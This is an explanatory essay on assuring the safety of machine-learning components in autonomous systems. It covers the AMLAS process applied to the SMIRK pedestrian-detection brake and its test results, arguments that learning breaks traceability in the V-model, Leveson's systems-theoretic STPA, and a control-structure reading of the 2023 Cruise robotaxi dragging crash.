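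SACE covers a system only until it goes into service. It also covers one system at a time, so it has no method for a fleet of cooperating vehicles. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE for trains still at the concept stage, so that developers can judge feasibility before they invest.

### The six stages for a learned component

AMLAS covers the bottom of the V-model, where training examples replace the written component specification. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service. SMIRK's detector is such a model. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside York, although they invited its developers to give a workshop.

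**Scoping**, the first stage, extends the conventional step of assigning requirements to components. Engineers state what the component must contribute to safety without mentioning machine learning, taking into account backup components and people who could step in. For SMIRK, representatives of all the partner organisations held a workshop and identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

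In the second stage, **requirements**, engineers write the closest thing to a component specification. They cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so they specify how often the component must be right and which variations it must tolerate. SMIRK's detector, for example, must identify upright pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy target from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, adapted other targets from earlier research, and checked in simulation that 93% was adequate for SMIRK.

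York's process departs furthest from convention in its third stage, **data management**. Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for the images to ensure that the collection was relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. One requires pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Another limits how much larger than the pedestrian a labelled box may be. A table links these requirements to the safety requirements they support. Reviewers can use it to trace the training data back to a safety requirement, although they cannot trace a network's parameters as they would lines of code. York's process thus keeps the principle of traceability and extends it to data. This only partly makes up for the untraceable parameters, because good data do not guarantee that training will produce a good detector.

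**Model learning**, the fourth stage, replaces programming. Borg and colleagues trained a version of YOLOv5, a freely available object detector, with about 7.5 million parameters. It draws a box around anything that might be a pedestrian and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. They set the detection threshold at 0.448, which kept false alarms on the development images within their limit of 0.1% per image.

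At this stage they also trained the out-of-distribution check, the second model, which looks for images unlike the training data. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has practised only on the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x₁ to xₘ are the m pixel values of the original and x′₁ to x′ₘ those of the reconstruction, SMIRK rejects the image when

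(1/m) Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² > 0.004

The check was unreliable at close range, so Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects within 10 metres. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object permanently. This rule is workable because the operational domain allows only one object at a time, but a single wrong rejection can leave a pedestrian without protection.

The fifth stage, **model verification**, extends the conventional practice of independent testing. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the model tested it on images that were not used in training. In the sixth stage, **model deployment**, engineers install the model in the complete system and test them together, as they would with any other component.

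### What SMIRK's tests found

Testers of an object detector first have to decide what counts as finding a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Under this rule, a box around a pedestrian's upper body can count as a false alarm, even though braking would be the right response.

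The independent tests used 208,884 images. The results within the distances set by the requirements were as follows.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
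| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the written requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On new images, the detector alone produced twice as many false alarms as allowed, although Borg and colleagues had chosen its threshold to meet the limit on the development images. Roughly half of the false alarms were pyramids, which the team had placed on the road as objects that should not trigger braking, and the other half were children. With the out-of-distribution check added, SMIRK rejected every pyramid and met the limit. York can fairly count this as a success for conventional safety engineering, because independent testing exposed a weak component and a second component compensated for it.

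The compensating check also led SMIRK to miss pedestrians in 2,762 more images, all with the pedestrian within 50 metres. According to the breakdown by pedestrian type, 2,546 of these showed the construction worker, who was the only adult man in the verification images and did not appear in the training data. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the close images. If he does, SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of those. The limit is 7%, but Borg and colleagues applied it to the average over all pedestrians, which passed. The only group they checked separately was children, whom they considered the most difficult, and the miss rate for children was well within the limit.

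The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% in their results. One of the two numbers is presumably a slip. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, so it meets the requirement only if 3% is the correct limit.

The tests of the complete system went better. Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 possible combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. They added 13 scenarios with geometric shapes and repeated all 38 with random variations of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, but in two of the original 25 scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian. In the worse case, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and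 the brakes barely slowed the car before the collision. The learned component had met its requirement to identify the pedestrian in time for braking to begin.

The safety case is meant to show only that the learned component meets the requirements assigned to it within its operational domain. Following AMLAS, it assumes that those requirements are the right ones, which the safety case for the whole car would have to show. Borg and colleagues also exclude deliberate attacks. The evidence that the system avoids ghost braking is especially thin, because the simulator contained only what people had put in it, and the only objects other than pedestrians were five kinds of simple solid. A real road also has animals, signs and shadows. SMIRK does show that a team outside York could carry out the process from hazards to test results and publish it in enough detail for others to find problems such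 as the construction worker.

### How much evidence is enough

Engineers could follow every stage of AMLAS and still not know whether to approve the brake. McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed" for a safety case. They also think other frameworks for autonomous systems generally lack objective criteria for compliance. Standards that follow the same approach have the same weakness.

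Part of this gap is older than machine learning. To know how much evidence is enough, engineers first need to know how much risk is tolerable, and Ladkin's discussion of the German roads showed that they cannot derive this from engineering. In the SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists. They explain that defining it is difficult because the public may accept less risk from an autonomous system than from a human operator, and because autonomy may introduce new risks while removing old ones. York addresses some of these issues in a separate process, SOCA, in which engineers argue that a system is ethically acceptable, considering among other things who benefits from it and who bears the risk. A technical process can reasonably take the tolerable level of risk as given, as conventional processes do.

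The other part of the gap is more serious. Even with a tolerable level of risk in hand, engineers need to know which tests, on how many images, would justify the claim that a component meets it. In conventional engineering, the safety integrity level provides at least a rough answer. AMLAS has no comparable scale. SMIRK's safety case would contain the same 34 items if the limit on missed pedestrians were 1% or 20%. (Whether testing could ever demonstrate the very low failure rates that regulators expect of some systems is a further question.)

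McDermid and colleagues reply that the guidance documents and worked examples help engineers interpret the approach, and that the work is still in progress. The examples now cover several fields. York and a satellite company applied AMLAS to a system that detects wildfires from orbit, where errors about a fire's size or position could endanger firefighters. York researchers also helped apply it to a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis. Preston, Sujan and Habli, in a paper for the 2025 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, mention a healthcare project on an existing AI platform, piloted in Copenhagen and applied to the Welsh Ambulance Service.

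Kuhn's account of exemplars strengthens this reply. If scientists learn what counts as a good solution more from model cases than from rules, safety engineers might learn what counts as enough evidence in the same way. But the model cases have to be sound. SMIRK's 93% target began as an illustration in the guidance, and simulation could show its adequacy only for simulated pedestrians. After the tests, the first three authors met, without a regulator or outside assessor, and concluded that SMIRK satisfied its two main safety requirements. The most useful precedent would be a system that independent assessors approved on the basis of a similar safety case and that then proved safe over years of use. SMIRK cannot become such a precedent because its developers rule out using it in a real vehicle.

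York's partial answer is in the structure of the argument. The SACE templates mark points where engineers must justify their confidence in a key item, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. This makes weak evidence easier to spot. At such a point, a reviewer could ask why SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians applies to the average and not to each type of pedestrian, but would still have no agreed standard for judging the answer.

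McDermid and colleagues also concede, more briefly, that engineers need to reconsider their long-established model of how failures arise. In that model, a fault such as a coding mistake produces an error in the system's internal state, and the error leads to an observable failure. When SMIRK ignores the construction worker, engineers can observe the failure and measure the reconstruction error that led to it, but they may find no faulty line of code or single parameter to correct. York's engineers can still analyse the consequences and add protection around the component, but conventional engineering also relies on removing the cause, which is harder here.

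## The view that machine learning breaks the established method

York's engineers concede that when a network fails, they may find no faulty line of code to correct. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further and thinks machine learning breaks the V-model itself. According to his colleague Shaw (2026) in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Koopman's reason is that the V-model relies on rigorous checks between one level and the next, whereas machine learning is probabilistic.

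### The traceability argument

"Probabilistic" does not quite capture the problem. Safety engineers have long used probabilities for hardware that wears out, and a trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image. The argument is stronger when it starts from what is missing in the network's development. For an emergency brake, it has four steps:

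1. Engineers trace each requirement to a design decision, and from there to a test. "Brake when a collision is less than four seconds away" becomes a comparison in the code, and a tester checks the comparison.
2. Tests cover a tiny fraction of the situations a car will meet, so passing them does not establish safety. They check whether the engineers did the design work properly. A failed test means that a mistake got through, and the engineers look for where it happened.
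3. A trained network has no such design work behind it, because nobody decided what any of its parameters should do.
4. The tests therefore have no design process to check. They show how the network performed on the test images, and engineers need some other reason to believe that it will perform as well on the rest.

Suppose a tester tries the four-second rule at 3.9 and 4.1 seconds. The code contains a single comparison, so the tester can be confident about 2.7 seconds without trying it. But if a pedestrian detector succeeds at 40 and 42 metres, nothing in its design guarantees that it will succeed at 41. It probably will, but the evidence for that is experience with similar networks.

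Some participants made a similar point at a week-long seminar that Koopman helped to organise in Germany in April 2024. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024) reports their argument that engineers have validated theories of how conventional components work and fail. Hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones, and engineers use these laws to decide what to test and how to repair a fault. Nobody yet has such a theory for learned models. These participants concluded that engineers should limit the models to functions whose failure people are willing to accept, and use those applications to learn more.

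### Five properties that undermine conventional steps

The National Academies committee lists five properties of learned models that make them hard to fit into safety engineering. It does not match each property to a step in the conventional method, but the matches are fairly clear.

Learned models make statistical errors, which makes it hard to verify that a component meets a strict requirement. The National Academies committee concludes that machine learning alone cannot reduce the error rates of image classifiers to the failure rates expected of critical systems, so engineers have to design systems that are safer than their learned components.

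Engineers also have trouble saying which inputs the training data cover, which makes it hard to measure test coverage and judge whether they have tested enough. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and images in such a large space tend to be far apart. Moving a pedestrian slightly to the left changes thousands of the numbers. Many developers also use data collected for another purpose, so nobody ever defined what the data should include.

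Learned models are poor at detecting new kinds of input, which makes it hard to keep a system within its operational domain. In an experiment described in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), Dietterich and a colleague trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and then gave it pictures from the other four. The network represented many of the new pictures as if they belonged to classes it knew. A network learns features that separate its training classes, and those features may not distinguish anything else. A run-time monitor that relies on the same features can therefore also miss new kinds of input.

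Design review does not work for large networks because their internals are hard to understand. The National Academies committee mentions a system that relied heavily on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If the system had been conventional code, a reviewer could have found a rule about snow by reading the code. With a network, engineers have to suspect the shortcut first and then test for it, such as by changing the backgrounds.

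Learned models are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to cause a large error. In the committee's example, a change too small for people to notice led a network to classify a school bus as an ostrich. This vulnerability undermines the use of safety margins, because engineers often assume a system that works in testing will also work under slightly different conditions. Researchers have developed defences, but the committee found that accuracy under attack on one well-established benchmark had not risen much above 70%.

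Only two of these properties, opaque internals and unclear coverage, directly support the traceability argument. Statistical errors and adversarial attacks would be a problem even if engineers could trace every parameter, and a better novelty detector would help even without any traceability.

### Why training data are an incomplete specification

A written specification can cover an unlimited number of cases in one sentence, such as "Identify every upright pedestrian within 80 metres", whereas a set of training images shows only particular pedestrians. The National Academies committee points out that developers cannot collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of camera image and laser scanner reading, so data will always be an incomplete specification.

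The gaps between examples matter less if the model behaves smoothly, meaning roughly that an input between two training examples gets an output between theirs. Safety depends on this assumption, but the committee warns that some learning algorithms have difficulty satisfying it. The examples can also be wrong, as when an annotator forgets to draw a box around a pedestrian and so specifies that the model should ignore that person.

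Still, a learned component can have written requirements, as SMIRK's detector did. Participants at the 2024 seminar saw a problem one level below the requirements, a "semantic gap" between the engineer's understanding of the task and the features that the component uses. They doubted that engineers could close this gap in advance for many complex systems, and expected engineers to alternate between testing the system and refining its requirements.

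### How much of the method is lost

The researchers who consider the conventional method inadequate disagree about how much of it engineers can keep. In one of the most sweeping statements, Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, hold that traditional techniques are "not applicable" to learning systems that act with increasing autonomy in open environments. Like Borg and colleagues, they use an automatic emergency brake as their example. Let S be the set of driving situations that engineers know to be safe, and let EB(S) be the situations that can result when the brake acts in one of them. The brake is safe if

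EB(S) ⊆ S

To prove that braking never takes the car from a safe situation to an unsafe one, engineers have to know which situations are safe and how the brake will behave in each. On an open road with a learned detector, they are uncertain about both.

Rueß and Burton argue that conventional safety engineering depends on a person who can take over, on deterministic behaviour that makes testing possible, and on a well-defined setting. Certification also requires a complete and correct specification before operation begins. They think AI systems violate all these conditions. An emergency brake, for example, has to act faster than a driver could. They say the engineering of safe AI is in its infancy, and they admit that many of their claims still need to be substantiated or disproved.

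Their analysis also weakens the case against machine learning in particular, by separating difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the technique. An unpredictable road makes a pedestrian detector's specification incomplete no matter how engineers build the detector. If programmers wrote the detector by hand, they would have code to review but still no complete definition of a pedestrian to review it against. Part of what people blame on machine learning therefore comes from giving machines harder tasks.

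The seminar participants also disagreed with one another. In one session they stressed the lack of a theory of learned models. In another they took a position that York's engineers could accept almost entirely. They reasoned that safety is a property of whole systems, so putting machine learning into individual components should not radically change the practice of system safety. They asked for more rigour in existing processes and for new methods to fill particular gaps, such as the one between functional requirements and data.

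SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from a German network of companies and research institutes, describes the present limits on controlling AI systems as "novel in kind and severe". The National Academies committee wants a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. The committee also uses the phrase "paradigm shift", but applies it to machine learning research, where it thinks researchers should stop studying components in isolation. For safety engineering, the committee would keep the phases of the V-model but change what happens in each one.

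### Software written by language models

Engineers now also use language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code, to write conventional programs. Shaw argues that the statistical basis of these models cannot support the firm assurances that safety engineering needs. She adds that much of what a program's users and designers know is never written down, so a model cannot learn it. She also argues that people who go straight from a request in ordinary language to a running program skip writing a specification and checking that it expresses what the users need.

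The traceability argument is weaker for code written by a language model than for a pedestrian detector. The model's parameters are as opaque as any other network's, but it writes ordinary code. Engineers can write a specification first, trace the code back to it and test each comparison, as they would with a human programmer's code. They cannot do this for a detector, because its parameters are the finished component.

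When a language model writes a program, engineers may lose the reasoning behind its design. Shaw reports that researchers at a 2026 conference on software architecture had largely succeeded in using AI to recover a program's modules and their connections from its code, but had largely failed to recover the ideas behind that structure. Without those ideas, an engineer who modifies the program years later may remove a precaution without realising it. Human programmers also leave their reasons unrecorded, but language models make the problem worse.

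Shaw proposes that engineers stop treating specifications as complete and correctness as all or nothing. They would record each important property as a set of entries of the form ⟨attribute, value, credibility, provenance⟩. For SMIRK, one entry might give the required limit of 7% on missed pedestrians. Another might give the measured rate of 3.2%, with an independent simulator test as its source and low credibility for real roads. Engineers could record evidence about learned and conventional components in the same way. Shaw believes that new technology may require people to adapt old theory but does not necessarily invalidate it, which is closer to York's conclusion than to Koopman's.

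### Redefining safety

Koopman has proposed changes to safety engineering's definitions as well as its methods. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) starts from ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety. The standard defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk" and limits hazards to those caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Koopman and Widen think this implicitly assumes that a car will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Manufacturers also tend to assess hazards one at a time, and to call the car safe when none of them poses an unreasonable risk.

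They then describe incidents that these definitions handle badly, most of them involving robotaxis, which are self-driving taxis:

- **Stopping as a danger.** A robotaxi that cannot handle a situation may stop to avoid a crash. In San Francisco, the fire department counted 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Nobody showed definitively that any of these had injured a person, but they delayed crews and took up their attention.
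- **Breaking the law by design.** A manufacturer programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The car did what its designers intended, and the result was a safety recall.
- **Leaving the operational domain.** Robotaxis drove into closed roads and emergency scenes. Some dragged fallen power lines along the street, and one got stuck in wet concrete.
- **Moving after a crash.** Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath.
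- **Risk concentrated on one group.** Eleven of the fire department's 74 cases happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

Koopman and Widen therefore propose broader definitions of the core terms, to cover open environments, a vehicle's duty to enforce its own operating limits, its effects on other road users and services, and legal and ethical constraints. The older definitions could leave most of these matters out because a human driver took care of them. Koopman and Widen stay as close to the existing definitions as they can and still consider existing hazard analysis methods applicable. Standards have already made some of these changes. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers hazards from incomplete requirements and technical limits, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, counts damage to property and the environment and considers the total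 risk of the vehicle.

The incidents are good evidence for widening the definitions, but they do not support the traceability argument. The rolling stops came from a deliberate decision, and one mass stranding came from an overloaded mobile phone network. Either could have happened with entirely conventional software. Broader definitions also take in harms that a safety engineer at a car company can do little about. Koopman and Widen, for example, include the possibility that robotaxis will draw passengers away from safer public transport. Some of these matters may belong with regulators and city governments, however safety is defined.

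### Learning from service and redesigning continually

In *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, Johansson and Koopman (2022) question the way committees write standards. Standards require manufacturers to follow certain practices on the assumption that they make products safer. Johansson and Koopman say it is still an open question whether they do, and think that engineers might be able to drop some practices and might need to add others. They propose that manufacturers start with a deployment that is already safe, then use what happens on the road to improve both the vehicle and the standard. Engineers would trace the links from the safety case to the practices, and from the practices to the results in service.

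For example, a standard might require two independent teams to label every training image. If detectors trained on images labelled once missed no more pedestrians in service than those trained on images labelled twice, the committee could drop the rule. Today it may have no systematic way to find out. But the committee can learn from outcomes only after people have accepted some risk, and it may learn slowly because serious accidents are rare. The proposal also needs the first deployment to be safe, so engineers still have to judge a learned component before it has a service record.

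Dietterich similarly considers a design never finished, because engineers make systems robust against the hazards they know about and, to save cost and weight, often leave little protection against others. In his view, engineers should keep the design process "on standby", including the options they rejected, so that they can resume it when a new hazard appears. They would look for anomalies and near misses to find new ways a system could fail before anyone is hurt.

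Near misses can be hard to recognise. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, and the car records that it kept its distance. To detect the near miss, the car would have to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped. Dietterich suggests this as a research topic.

Continual redesign forces engineers to repeat much of the verification, because retraining a network may change its behaviour on images unrelated to the original problem. When programmers correct a line of code, by contrast, they can often work out which other functions depend on it. The seminar participants wanted tools to update safety cases automatically as systems and evidence change, but noted that safety cases still lack the standard structure such tools would need.

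### Did traceability ever show safety?

Traceability connects a program to its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. Shaw retells an example that Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer, published forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were after a fault. The plant's engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values, such as a valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve to add catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. A reviewer could have traced the code to the requirement without finding anything wrong.

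Conventional software also depends on data that may escape the usual checks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated the program months earlier, and in Shaw's paraphrase, it first explained that it had released only data.

Johansson and Koopman's proposal raises a related problem for Koopman's own argument. If nobody has firmly established that the practices in safety standards make products safer, nobody can say how much safety is lost when engineers abandon one. Defenders of the V-model can point to the excellent safety record of airliners, but airliners also benefit from backup systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigation, so it is hard to tell how much traceability contributed.

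Critics of machine learning can answer by pointing to the missing theory of failure. They can accept that traceability never proved a product safe but argue that it gave engineers a reason to generalise from the cases they tested, as with the four-second rule. It also helped engineers find the cause of a failure and check that a repair had removed it. The reactor's programmers, for example, could correct their mistake once they understood it. This answer is convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "machine learning breaks the V-model". Machine learning breaks the inference from tested to untested cases at the level of the learned component, but engineers can still trace requirements at the levels above it.

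### Can requirements on behaviour and data restore the link?

Under AMLAS, engineers write requirements for the training data and trace each to a safety requirement. The National Academies committee would also have engineers divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and decide how much data each learned component needs for each scenario and how that data must vary. They would choose the amount by plotting accuracy against the number of training examples and extending the curve to the accuracy they want. A separate team would collect its own data for verification. Developers would train for lower error rates in the scenarios where mistakes do the most harm, instead of minimising a single average error rate.

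The committee calls this a fundamental change in how developers build learned systems. It would also have exposed SMIRK's weakness with the construction worker if each type of pedestrian had had a separate limit.

Engineers can also search for the data they lack. Dietterich describes work by Wang and colleagues, who started with recordings of expert driving and altered the behaviour of other vehicles in simulation to make a self-driving system fail. Collisions rose by 376%. Retraining the system on the original data and the altered cases reduced crashes, but it still crashed in 17.7% of the altered cases. The scenarios were designed to cause failures, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often the system would crash in ordinary driving.

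These methods let engineers trace the training data back to the requirements again, and testing shows how the component behaves in each scenario. But engineers still cannot establish how the data determine the component's behaviour on inputs that fall between the examples. The National Academies committee admits that the validity of learned components depends on the training data varying in every way that will matter in service, which nobody can check before deployment. Collecting novel examples does not solve this problem, because an example is no longer novel once engineers train on it.

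Dietterich has proposed a check on the behaviour between examples. Take two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and a number α between 0 and 1 that marks a point between them. The check looks for the point where the network's output f differs most from a straight line between its outputs for the two examples:

max over α of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

Suppose a detector gives a confidence of 0.9 for a pedestrian at 20 metres and 0.8 for the same pedestrian at 30 metres. A straight line between those values gives 0.85 at 25 metres. If the detector gives 0.3 there, 0.55 lower, engineers have found a gap. They can obtain a correctly labelled example at that distance, retrain the network and repeat the search until they find no more gaps.

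For this to work, the inputs must vary meaningfully. Averaging the pixels of the two images would produce two faint pedestrians at different distances, so Dietterich would vary properties such as distance and speed in a simulator. If the difference were small enough everywhere, engineers would have a reason to trust the network at 41 metres after testing it at 40 and 42. He argues that tools like these let engineers integrate machine learning into the safety engineering process, and he keeps every conventional step from defining the operational domain to maintenance. But the check is still a thesis proposal, and Dietterich warns that existing methods for calculating the difference may not scale.

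## The view that safety engineering needed a new model before AI

Dietterich's check would give engineers more reason to trust a trained network, but Nancy Leveson of MIT thinks a system can be unsafe even if all its components are trustworthy, however they are made. In *The Need for New Paradigms in Safety Engineering* (2009), she argued that many assumptions behind the traditional techniques no longer hold for complex, high-technology systems. Those techniques rest on reliability theory, which deals with how often parts fail. She proposed a model based on systems theory, which deals with how parts interact. She published this before the recent advances in neural networks, so on her view the discipline already had the weakness that AI exposes.

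### Accidents in which no part breaks

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson had already argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen. Ishimatsu (2009), summarising the paper for an MIT class, lists seven changes, including tighter links between the parts of a system and more complex relationships between people and automation. Leveson told the trade magazine *Control*, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed."

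Her followers often cite the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that the craft had touched down. The computer then switched off the engines, as it was supposed to do after landing. Slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, put the lander 40 metres above the surface at that moment.

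The same slides distinguish reliability from safety. A robotaxi that will not start is unreliable but harmless. The lander's software destroyed the craft while reliably carrying out its instructions. Engineers who use failure mode analysis can therefore work on harmless failures and overlook dangerous behaviour by parts that have not failed.

Whether it is true that "nothing failed" depends partly on what "failure" means. Somebody should have required the software to ignore signals from the legs until the craft was near the ground, and IEC 61508 would class that omission as a systematic failure. Leveson's argument is stronger as a point about how engineers look for hazards. If they list the components and ask how each could break, they may never consider what signal a working sensor will send while the legs unfold.

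Adding parts can also make a system less safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a partial meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium that designers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove hazards or simplify the design, and they rank backup parts among the least effective and most costly measures. The ISO/IEC guide also puts redesign before protective devices, so on this point Leveson's group is closer to established doctrine than the talk of new paradigms suggests.

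### The accident model and the hazard analysis

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Designers, managers and regulators set constraints on what a system may do, and an accident happens when those constraints are not enforced. An analyst using STAMP to study the *Challenger* accident would ask both why the O-ring did not hold back the hot gas and why the organisation allowed the launch.

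The basic unit of the new model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Leveson holds that accidents often happen when this "process model" does not match the real process. In the lander's case, the computer's process model wrongly had the craft already on the ground.

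Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this idea before an accident happens. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real systems. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, can illustrate the method's four steps.

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the system states that could lead to them. One hazard is a car closing on a pedestrian without braking. They turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the car must brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent".
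2. **The control structure.** They draw the controllers as a hierarchy. VTT, a Finnish research institute, describes arrows that carry commands down and feedback up. For SMIRK, the diagram would include the driver and the braking software, and could extend to the manufacturer and the regulator.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous. A controller can give a command that is unsafe, fail to give one that is needed, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. For "brake at full power", the first of these is ghost braking and the second is a missed pedestrian.
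4. **Loss scenarios.** They ask how each unsafe action could come about, or how a correct command could go wrong on its way to the brakes. In one scenario, the check for unfamiliar images rejects a real pedestrian. In another, the driver trusts the system too much to brake.

Thomas's earlier *STPA Introduction* (2020) includes flawed assumptions, missing requirements and human confusion among the causes that STPA's fourth step can find. STPA produces scenarios, including some in which every part meets its specification, whereas a fault tree ends in basic failures to which engineers can assign probabilities.

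STPA suits learned components in one respect. Analysts can decide that a braking command is unsafe without knowing how the pedestrian detector works, so they do not need a component specification, which learned components lack. York's engineers separate errors in a system's world model from errors in its decisions, in much the same way that Leveson separates the process model from the rules a controller applies to it.

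### What went wrong in the Cruise robotaxi

Koopman and Widen's incidents include a crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023, in which a robotaxi with nobody on board dragged a pedestrian. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later filed two investigations with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with officials and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their findings into one timeline and drew safety lessons that were outside the scope of both investigations.

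A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one. A Nissan hit her there at 21.7 miles per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi began to brake only a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started driving towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

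Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the dragging. It traced the dragging to the collision software, which misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software had the wrong position for her. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software looked for another place to stop.

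An engineer could draw this accident as a fault tree in which the car drags someone if a person is underneath, the software registers a side impact, and the map is wrong. According to Exponent, correcting either of the last two would probably have kept the car stationary. Component analysis therefore works well here, because it identifies two specific repairs.

The old approach might not have found them in advance. Pulling over was a safety measure, meant to get the car out of traffic. An analyst who lists failures would ask what happens if the car cannot pull over, but in this case the measure worked and caused the injury. The old approach did limit the harm. Cruise's cars monitored themselves for malfunctions, and the software treated the wheel slip caused by the pedestrian's body as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

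The investigators' account of the first impact is less settled. Exponent's summary says that the robotaxi may not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman, citing calculations elsewhere in Exponent's report, says that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. At 18.4 miles per hour, or v = 8.2 metres per second, stopping within d = 6.6 metres requires a deceleration of

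v² / 2d ≈ 5.1 m/s²

or about half the acceleration of gravity. That assumes an instant response, and harder braking would leave only a fraction of a second for the software and brakes to react.

Koopman is more critical of what the car did earlier. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a trained model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but speeding up was a bad decision even if no component malfunctioned, because it left less time to react to a surprise. Koopman also notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

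### What the control structure adds

Neither Koopman nor the investigators used STPA, but its steps can be applied to the facts they collected. The loss is injury to a person, and the hazard is a car that moves with someone underneath. The matching constraint, which is nearly the same as a rule Koopman proposes, is that after a collision the car must stay still until it is clear where everyone nearby is.

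The command "pull over" can be unsafe in all four ways. Giving it is dangerous when a person is under the car, and not giving it is dangerous when the car is blocking a fire engine. The command can also come too early, before anyone has looked at the scene, or continue too long, after the wheels have begun to slip. The crash combined three of these problems.

The analysis then moves up the hierarchy:

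| Controller | What it controls | What it had wrong, or could not do | Missing or late feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car's movement | Registered a side impact | A side camera showed her legs, but the software did not classify them |
| Remote staff in Arizona | Help for the car after an incident | Could not stop it from setting off | They connected after it had begun to move |
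| Cruise's incident team | Severity rating and company response | First rated the crash as minor | The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff got no notice until 6:28 |
| State regulator | The permit for driverless cars | Did not know about the dragging, by its own account | Cruise's staff did not mention it, and a poor connection disrupted the video |

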